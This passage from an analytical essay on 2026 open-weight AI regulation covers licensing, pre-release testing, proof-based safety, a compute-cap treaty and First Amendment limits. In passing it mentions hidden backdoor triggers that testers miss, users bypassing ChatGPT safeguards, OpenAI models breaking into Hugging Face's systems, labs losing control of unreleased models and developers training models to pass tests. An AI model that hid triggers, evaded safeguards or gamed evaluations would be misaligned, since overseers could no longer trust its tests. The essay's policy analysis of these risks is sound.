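For the third step, they cite image recognition, where the compute needed to train a model to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, then a leading open language model, cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At $1.44 an hour, the lowest cloud price they quote, that is roughly $800,000.

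The 2026 essay still opposes licensing. It argues that restrictions would now provide a delay of a few months at most, because open models follow so closely behind closed ones. But it concedes that a short delay can be useful. Voluntary evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and the essay ranks them low on its scale of extraordinary measures.

The 2023 argument's warning about "draconian" surveillance has held up less well than the rest. The open models that approach the frontier still come from well-funded companies such as Moonshot, and a government could watch a small number of companies without surveilling everyone else. The harder problem is that several of these companies are in China, where an American licence has no force.

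Their other objection is that a licence would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and would give those companies more influence over later rules. Economists call this regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of deliberately pursuing it by using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In August he called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval while China pressed ahead. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports both the accusation and Amodei's reply.

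Amodei answered that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models, and he said the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones. He also argued that AI's need for computation concentrates economic power anyway, and that open models only partly solve this because they need computation too. Kahn added that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he accepted that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

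The restaurant comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and far fewer competitors could enter the AI market. Amodei's exemptions are a better answer because they protect a small laboratory with a modest model. But that protection ends once the model is good enough to compete with Anthropic's, which is when a free alternative would matter most to customers. Whether the rule then keeps the laboratory out of the market depends on what compliance costs.

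Sacks's claim about motive adds little to this case. Anthropic would profit from some restrictions on open models, but a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Nvidia's profits from open models aren't evidence against its arguments either.

### Regulating use instead of models

The remaining premise is that the law should regulate what people do with AI, leaving developers free to experiment without licences or technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) summarise this view, which others hold, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting releases is unfair because it burdens companies whose tools someone could misuse, and all their honest users, for wrongs that someone else commits.

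They give two American precedents from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

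The EleutherAI brief, published in July 2023 while European negotiators were still writing the AI Act, applied the same idea to open development. Its six signatories, including GitHub and Hugging Face, wanted the Act to make clear that developers would not fall under it merely for building open-source components together and posting them in public repositories. They accepted that regulators should check AI systems when someone puts them into service or on the market. They got only part of what they wanted, because the European Commission now treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face all signed the 2026 letter, so they evidently still hold the general view, though the letter does not repeat the brief's detailed proposals.

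Punishing misuse works when the police can find the culprit and when the threat of punishment deters people. Open models make the first harder, since nobody monitors what a person does on private hardware, and neither condition helps much after a pandemic has begun. Regulating users also does little about harm that no user intended, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. (A licence to release models would not have stopped that either, because it happened during the developer's own testing.)

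Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is resilience, which means making society harder to damage whatever tools an attacker has. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, and they don't depend on keeping model weights secret. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this so far and is not known for being good at it. Their alternative would require a government they call sclerotic to coordinate many agencies and industries at once. It may still be the better policy, but the protections may not be ready when the next model is released.

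Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both targets and would regulate large developers as organisations. A small institute would then presumably be exempt from the rules no matter what it published, while a company the size of Meta would have the same duties for open and closed models. The higher tiers in California's law and the July FRONTIER Act, which depend on a developer's revenue, already work partly this way.

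### How much gating they oppose

Sacks objects to any regulatory agency for AI, so he would oppose even a quick, inexpensive official check. Kapoor and Narayanan reject licences and restrictions on open weights, but they count transparency rules, audits and safe harbours for safety research as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do.

The letter's signatories ask for less than Sacks does. They reject prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they speak well of rigorous evaluation. A company could sign the letter and still accept a compulsory test before release, or a narrow restriction on a model that had proved dangerous. Five signatories later promised to hire outside auditors under the September accord with the White House. The signatories are also arguing against a ban that hardly anyone will defend in public. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked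 in August who was leading the other side and found that "Nobody's admitted to it."

Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects is also a signatory, holds a more qualified view. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, he argues that a national ban would only move the best open models to another country. He also estimates that running a model as large as Mythos would take about 100 high-end processors and cost some $10,000 a day, which rules out most of the people who could download it. Yet he accepts that hacking ability might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights becomes morally grey, and he is open to regulating specific capabilities if the evidence calls for it. His confidence also rested partly on the 6 to 18 months that open models usually took to match closed ones, a delay he called "a total blessing", though Kimi K3 appeared three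 months after the article.

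## The case for testing every sufficiently capable model

Lambert accepts that some abilities could make it irresponsible to publish a model's weights, so someone has to find out whether a particular model has them. Supporters of capability-based testing want outsiders to check before release, whether the model is open or closed, and would exempt weaker models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called in writing for outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release.

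### Why the test has to come first

According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei thinks biological risks may follow soon and could be much harder to manage. Supporters of testing need only believe that an open model might be that dangerous and that a test could reveal it.

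Developers are also poor judges of their own models because they have a financial interest in releasing them and can miss problems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

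These two points apply to closed models as much as to open ones. The timing of the test is especially important for open models because nobody can revoke a download. Wrongly holding back a harmless open model delays its users by some weeks or months, whereas wrongly letting a dangerous one through is permanent. This difference would justify some testing even if dangerous results were rare, provided the tests were good enough to find them.

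Mishcon de Reya accepts the security argument in principle but doubts that keeping weights closed achieves much in the long run. Capabilities spread, thieves steal models, and states can train their own, so closed weights may only delay attackers. Restrictions mostly hinder less capable attackers, but those are the attackers a downloadable model would help most, since they could not have built one themselves. Delay is also useful to defenders. Lehane cites a colleague's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use the best models to repair critical systems before similar offensive abilities become widespread. Testing models before release warns defenders that this period is ending.

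### Anthropic's framework

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure rules. Amodei explains why in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy, where he says a fixed list of requirements is likely to direct 95 per cent of the effort to items that matter very little. The company therefore backed the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

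Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aircraft, and wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration to have the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the essay on 10 June that sets out how this might work. It would apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers four risks:

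- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three

A covered developer would test its models for all four, publish a summary of the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, try the company's most capable models and question the company, then publish a review of its conclusions. Companies might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

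A government agency would then review the documents. It could act if the developer had not completed the reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict models already in use.

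Anthropic is less definite about these powers than Amodei's essay suggests. It presents them as options, says policymakers could begin with something lighter, and lists ways to prevent abuse, such as requiring the agency to go to court for each penalty or to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

The framework does not mention open-weight models, and its timetable suits closed ones better. A developer would publish a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, when it deployed the model, and the agency would judge the company's models "as deployed". The framework does not require the developer to wait for that judgment before release. The agency could still restrict a closed model a month later, but an order restricting an open model would come too late to have much effect. Because an open release can't be reversed, the law would need a waiting period,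 like the 30 days in the White House framework for closed models.

Anthropic also does not say how large a risk has to be to count as "significant". Under one of its safeguards, the agency is not allowed to act on its own view of the risk, so the evaluators in effect decide what "significant" means, and two evaluators could decide differently. OpenAI's June proposal had the same gap. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of that proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found no definition of its central term, "severe risk". Khan adds that specialists have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

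Anthropic answers that waiting for a perfect policy would mean having none while the risks grow. Amodei's experience with fixed lists is also a good reason to keep exact thresholds out of the statute. But someone still has to choose a threshold before the first test. Open developers especially need to know it in advance, because they cannot launch a borderline model under close monitoring and see what happens.

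### The July statement and its critics

The framework left open how Anthropic's policy would apply to open models. In a statement by Amodei on 27 July, Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes the proposed ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Amodei argues that the ban would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping the people he worries about, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would test every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous. He supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

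The statement also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation of rivals' models. In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that this would spare open models in name only while banning "Everything That Makes Them Good." He asks what a crackdown on distillation adds to safety if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them. In his view, it only hurts cheaper competitors.

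Amodei's answer concerns geopolitics. He believes distillation lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips, and his main fear is an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI. Mishcon de Reya replies that a worry about the wrong state having a capability may be sound American policy but "is not a safety argument". Masnick's objection is therefore a good one against the package as a whole, but it barely weakens the case for testing, which a government could adopt without restricting distillation.

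He objects to testing itself on the familiar grounds of regulatory capture, and the reply is again that weaker models are exempt. Mishcon de Reya calls this exemption "the right structure" but says AI laboratories should not calibrate it alone. Khan, writing about OpenAI's version, warns of a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier tier and says much depends on who pays. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or a common industry fund. Either could spare a new open developer the evaluator's fee, but not the staff time or the delay.

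Masnick also thinks vetting technologies in advance has tended to work badly. Amodei's essay provides some support for this. He cites the regulation of drugs, cars and aircraft as a model for AI, but later complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and that a flood of AI-assisted discoveries would overload the system. A similar delay would be absurd for AI models, which are out of date within months. A fixed deadline for testing would avoid such delays, but the testers might not finish in time.

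Finally, Masnick points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and suggests that "crying wolf" is its marketing strategy. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* count in which about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. If this is marketing, it has hurt the company, because critics said the warnings helped bring about the June export controls on Anthropic's own models. Compulsory tests would also apply to its Claude models. But there is good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the part of the rule that holds back open releases, because the company would lose nothing from it.

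### Who should set the standards

Others who want compulsory testing disagree with Anthropic mainly about who should be in charge of it. On 14 July, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules in a September article. A week later, on 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders that government, not companies, should set the standards.

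| | Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI (September) | Civil-society letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A government agency, relying on outside evaluators | A standards body under federal oversight | Congress and federal institutions | Government |
| Models covered | Set by training compute and the developer's revenue or spending | Those above set benchmark scores | The most capable, from a "handful" of large laboratories | "Advanced" models, not defined |
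| Power to stop a release | Several options | None at first; later, a pass required for the US market | Not specified | Binding standards, with no mechanism specified |
| Open models | Same tests as closed models, under the July statement | Same tests as closed models | Frontier rules should not become a policy on open weights | Not mentioned |

Hassabis would base the testing body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory. The testing body would update its tests often and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

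Hassabis's threshold also fits the goal of testing every sufficiently capable model better than Anthropic's does. A small company that built a very dangerous model cheaply would escape Anthropic's framework because it would not meet the revenue or spending condition. Hassabis's plan would cover the company because of its model's benchmark scores. Anthropic acknowledges that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

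Hassabis wants the body running by the end of 2026. He warned in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber abilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed his plan. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment.

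Foreign developers are a problem for all these plans. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, they have little reason to seek American approval apart from access to the American market. Market access is a weak incentive for a company that publishes weights, since people can download them from a server abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

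OpenAI has moved towards stricter rules but remains vague about enforcement. Its June proposal would have made CAISI test models before release, but Khan notes that CAISI could not have blocked a release and that developers could have gone ahead if the tests missed their deadline. By September, Lehane wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. He also warned against safety rules becoming "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier. That is a good reason to exempt most open models, but it does not settle how to treat one that is at the frontier. Lehane expects open models to get closer to it.

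The civil-society letter objects to letting companies set the rules at all. It argues that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. It therefore calls for compulsory independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one. Hassabis supports an industry-funded body on the grounds that testing needs a lot of computation and world-class specialists, whom industry money would help to attract. But there are only about five frontier laboratories, and Khan thinks the government might test models from so few faster and more independently than a new sector of private assessors.

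Open developers have a particular reason to care who runs the testing. Under Hassabis's plan, companies that sell closed models would probably provide much of the funding for the body that decides whether free competitors may enter the American market. He would give independent members a majority on its board and include open-source representatives, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. A government agency would not depend on those companies' money but would be exposed to the political favouritism that the Center for American Progress warns about. Anthropic's proposed safeguards, especially equal treatment of equally capable models and a fast appeal to the courts, would matter at least as much to an open developer as to Anthropic.

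## The case for proof or treaty limits before release

Each of these testing plans would let a developer release a model that passes, but some researchers want a stricter standard for the most advanced models because a pass means only that the testers found nothing dangerous. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of launch. Someone could also hide a trigger for harmful behaviour in a model so well that testers could not realistically find it. They compare this reliance on testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade only after engineers developed a better theory.

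Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of highly capable systems to provide a mathematical guarantee of safety. Other researchers think it may take decades to learn how to make such systems safe, and propose an international treaty against building them until we know how.

### A guarantee for a DNA machine

A guarantee of this kind has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of the paper's suggested applications is a laboratory machine that makes DNA to order and must never make a dangerous virus, whoever sends the order.

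1. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, so here it has to connect DNA sequences with disease. Nobody can predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, but the model can be cautious instead of exact. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests starting from the fact that a virus has to get into human cells to infect someone. The model would compare each protein that the ordered DNA encodes with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and count the order as dangerous unless it could rule out entry.
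2. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. Here it could be that the machine never makes a sequence that the world model counts as dangerous.
3. The verifier checks a proof that the machine's control software meets the specification for every possible order, including orders that no tester has thought of.

The finished machine would refuse too much rather than too little. Ammann, who contributed to the original paper, accepts that the rule would block some helpful gene therapies.

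Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a program of about 300 lines that can check any proof in a standard system covering all of mainstream mathematics. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the control software and the proof, as long as people trusted the checking program and had written the right specification.

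### Chips that run only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the check into hardware. Each program would carry its own proof, and a chip would run the program only if the proof met an agreed specification. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to use such chips. They compare this with drug approval, except that the chips would enforce the requirement. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that human-level AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

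These chips would reject today's language models. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the models' inner workings "far too messy" for easy verification, and do not expect the programs that eventually pass to be neural networks. They would use a network to discover a method, have another AI extract the method as ordinary code, and then prove that the code is safe. Nobody has done this for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but Tegmark's talk describes a toy version. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool wrote Python code that did the same thing, and a proof established that the code worked for all numbers, including those outside the training set.

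A proof applies to one exact program, which would be a further problem for models that people can freely modify. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the old proof no longer covers the model. A hospital that fine-tuned a model to write better medical notes would need a new proof, even if the change was harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose having a separate verifier check an AI's outputs before they take effect, so that no one has to prove anything about the network itself. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the verifier, so once a developer publishes the weights, this design also depends on controlling the hardware.

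Tegmark and Omohundro see open models as a reason to change the hardware. They mention a language model whose weights leaked within a week of Meta giving academics access to it. If all powerful chips checked proofs, developers could publish whatever they liked, since harmful versions would not run. But this would require replacing or controlling the chips people already own, and whoever wrote the specification would decide what everyone else's computers could do.

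### What a proof leaves out

The main objection is that a proof covers only what is in the world model and the specification. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest, such as a faulty transistor or the landing itself.

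The DNA machine has the same weakness. Dickson notes that a sequence can cause harm without being a virus, for example if someone inserts it into human cells with a gene-editing tool. If the world model covered only viruses that enter cells by themselves, the machine could be dangerous despite a valid proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that biologists do not know what all human DNA does, so the necessary modelling is far beyond current science. He attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship. He has called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration.

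Ammann replies that a world model has to be cautious but does not have to be complete. Engineers can also monitor a system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if events don't match the model's predictions. She argues that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system proved safe for *n* steps should then stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1 per cent, that is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Someone still has to estimate ε, because the proof can't supply it.

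The reply is convincing for narrow machines in well-understood settings, but much less so for the models that open developers publish. Ammann concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and that it offers no guarantees about large AI models themselves. A law requiring proof before release would therefore effectively ban publishing language models for now.

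Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a ban could be justified because a theorem of Gödel's implies that any safety property without a proof can be violated. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists when the property holds. That proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so a model without a known proof is not necessarily dangerous.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would become much better at finding proofs, and it has. The harder problem now is stating what to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates safety rules from plain language into formal logic, the result is usually well formed but often means something different from the original. A developer could then have a valid proof of the wrong rule. The survey also found that only run-time monitoring has reached real products, and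 its guarantees extend just one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to finish its task safely.

Work on the other parts is also at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites trained world models whose error researchers could measure, but presents a general, formally checkable world model as a goal for the next generation of AI. Ordinary software rarely comes with proofs either, because proving it has taken so much expert labour, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

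The clearest sign of where the field is going is a programme that Dalrymple launched at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has put £59 million into it. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a planned round of machine-learning research because ordinary frontier models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026 the programme had a new plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* thesis, which says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for proving that software is secure, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

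ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also attributes the change to rapid progress, which it says disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme is now preparing for dangerous models to be available to anyone, and is using proofs to protect systems that people might use those models to attack. This is close to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend instead of restricting models.

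### A treaty that caps training

A treaty could apply before anyone knows how to write such proofs. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

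| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify | Restricted |

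The main cap is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's disclosure law begins. Two well-known open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), are already above it. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one above the cap. The separate limit on further training matters for open models because people around the world already have the weights of models above the main cap and could try to improve them.

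Scher and colleagues would restrict research because a cap on computation would not hold by itself. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would need only 10²² a little over four years later, and training it would soon no longer require approval. A single discovery can also bring a large gain at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of progress. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against licensing partly because of the same trend, which MIRI wants to stop.

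The restrictions would cover work on more capable general models and on anything that undermines the monitoring, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services to look for violations. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and admit that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

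Much independent research could continue, including interpretability work on published models, but the models would get steadily older. A university group with 17 H100s, which cost a little over $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored facility. A researcher studying how models learn might need legal advice before publishing a finding that made training more efficient.

The authors list other drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, the end of America's technological lead, possible leaks of sensitive information, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable, and because a test just before release would come too late if the model was already dangerous inside the company. The restrictions could last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include a record of solving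 alignment problems over several years and broad agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence.

The drawbacks are easier to justify for someone who accepts that estimate of the risk, but the case still depends on nearly every country complying. The authors estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. They also concede that the full agreement lacks political support for now, so they suggest starting with transparency measures.

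*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed such a treaty, borrowing from those on nuclear and chemical weapons. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder request on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not commit themselves to a cap.

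### Publishing research and releasing weights under the First Amendment

Any American version of these proposals would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A treaty would not change this, because treaties cannot override constitutional rights in American law. The main difficulty is the rule against prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing system that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

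In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat restrictions on research and on weights as separate legal questions. (Scher also co-wrote the MIRI treaty.) They expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which is presumed unconstitutional. In 1971 the U.S. government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, and lost. To win, it would have had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

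In 1979 a federal judge did find that the government had met this standard, and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The judge had evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a prediction. Mark and Scher think only hard evidence of danger could justify restraining AI research. MIRI's research limits are therefore the part of its treaty most likely to fail in an American court.

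Weights probably have less protection. The leading case is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. American law classed encryption software as a military item, so he needed a licence. A federal court held in 1996 that the program's source code, which people can read, was speech, and that the licensing rule was a prior restraint. An appeal court upheld the result in 1999, but the decision is not binding precedent and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

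Mark and Scher compare weights with object code, the form of a program written for machines. Engineers read and discuss training algorithms, but nobody discusses billions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher overstate the appeal court's decision when they say it denied protection to object code. The judges ruled on source code and left object code undecided. A developer could argue that publishing weights is how researchers share a result for others to examine. Later courts have often upheld restrictions on software, including software for making untraceable guns, because of what the software does, without settling whether it is speech.

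Mark and Scher think the government could require a licence to release model weights even if weights are speech. The system would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. They add that courts may not insist on these safeguards if the rule targets what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses. If a court decided that the rule did target content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher expect this to be easier for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges might find too abstract.

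A requirement for mathematical proof would satisfy some of the safeguards unusually well, since a formal specification is a very clear standard and a computer can check a proof quickly. But it would reverse the burden of justification, because Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe, whereas a government that licenses speech must show why it should refuse a licence. If a court decided that weights were speech, it might well reject a rule that blocked every model without a proof, including models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

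The treaty's limits on chips would be easier to defend, because hardware is outside the First Amendment. Mark and Scher say any broad restriction would still need a clear new law from Congress, because recent Supreme Court decisions stop agencies from stretching old statutes to cover major economic questions. The Commerce Department did use existing export-control powers against Anthropic's two models in June 2026, but those models were closed. Using the same powers to stop a developer from posting weights would be much more like what Bernstein challenged.

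## Which open developers the thresholds would reach

Most of the laws and bills depend on a compute threshold, and anyone can estimate how much computation a model's training took:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active for each token.

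For a model with 32 billion parameters, all active, and 6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about an eighth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and just over a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in the American state laws. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold.

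The estimate is too rough to show whether the model reaches a threshold this close. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run, took 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total training computation. If the 30 trillion tokens cover only the main run, post-training at 10 per cent of the total would bring the model to exactly 10²⁵.

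### Where real models fall

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Ai2's flagship language model, which has 32 billion parameters. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that the model was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so it nearly matches the first example. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, with unusually complete training records. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives figures for Moonshot's previous flagship.

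| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, a non-profit | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Mohamed bin Zayed University | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, a start-up | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| K2-Horizon 32B | Mohamed bin Zayed University | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 46% |

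The university's 32-billion-parameter model took nearly twice as much computation as its 375-billion-parameter one, because all of the smaller model's parameters are active and it was trained on more tokens. Before post-training, the six models together took about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the university could have used all that computation on a single model and stayed just under the European threshold. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes another open project that in October was training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

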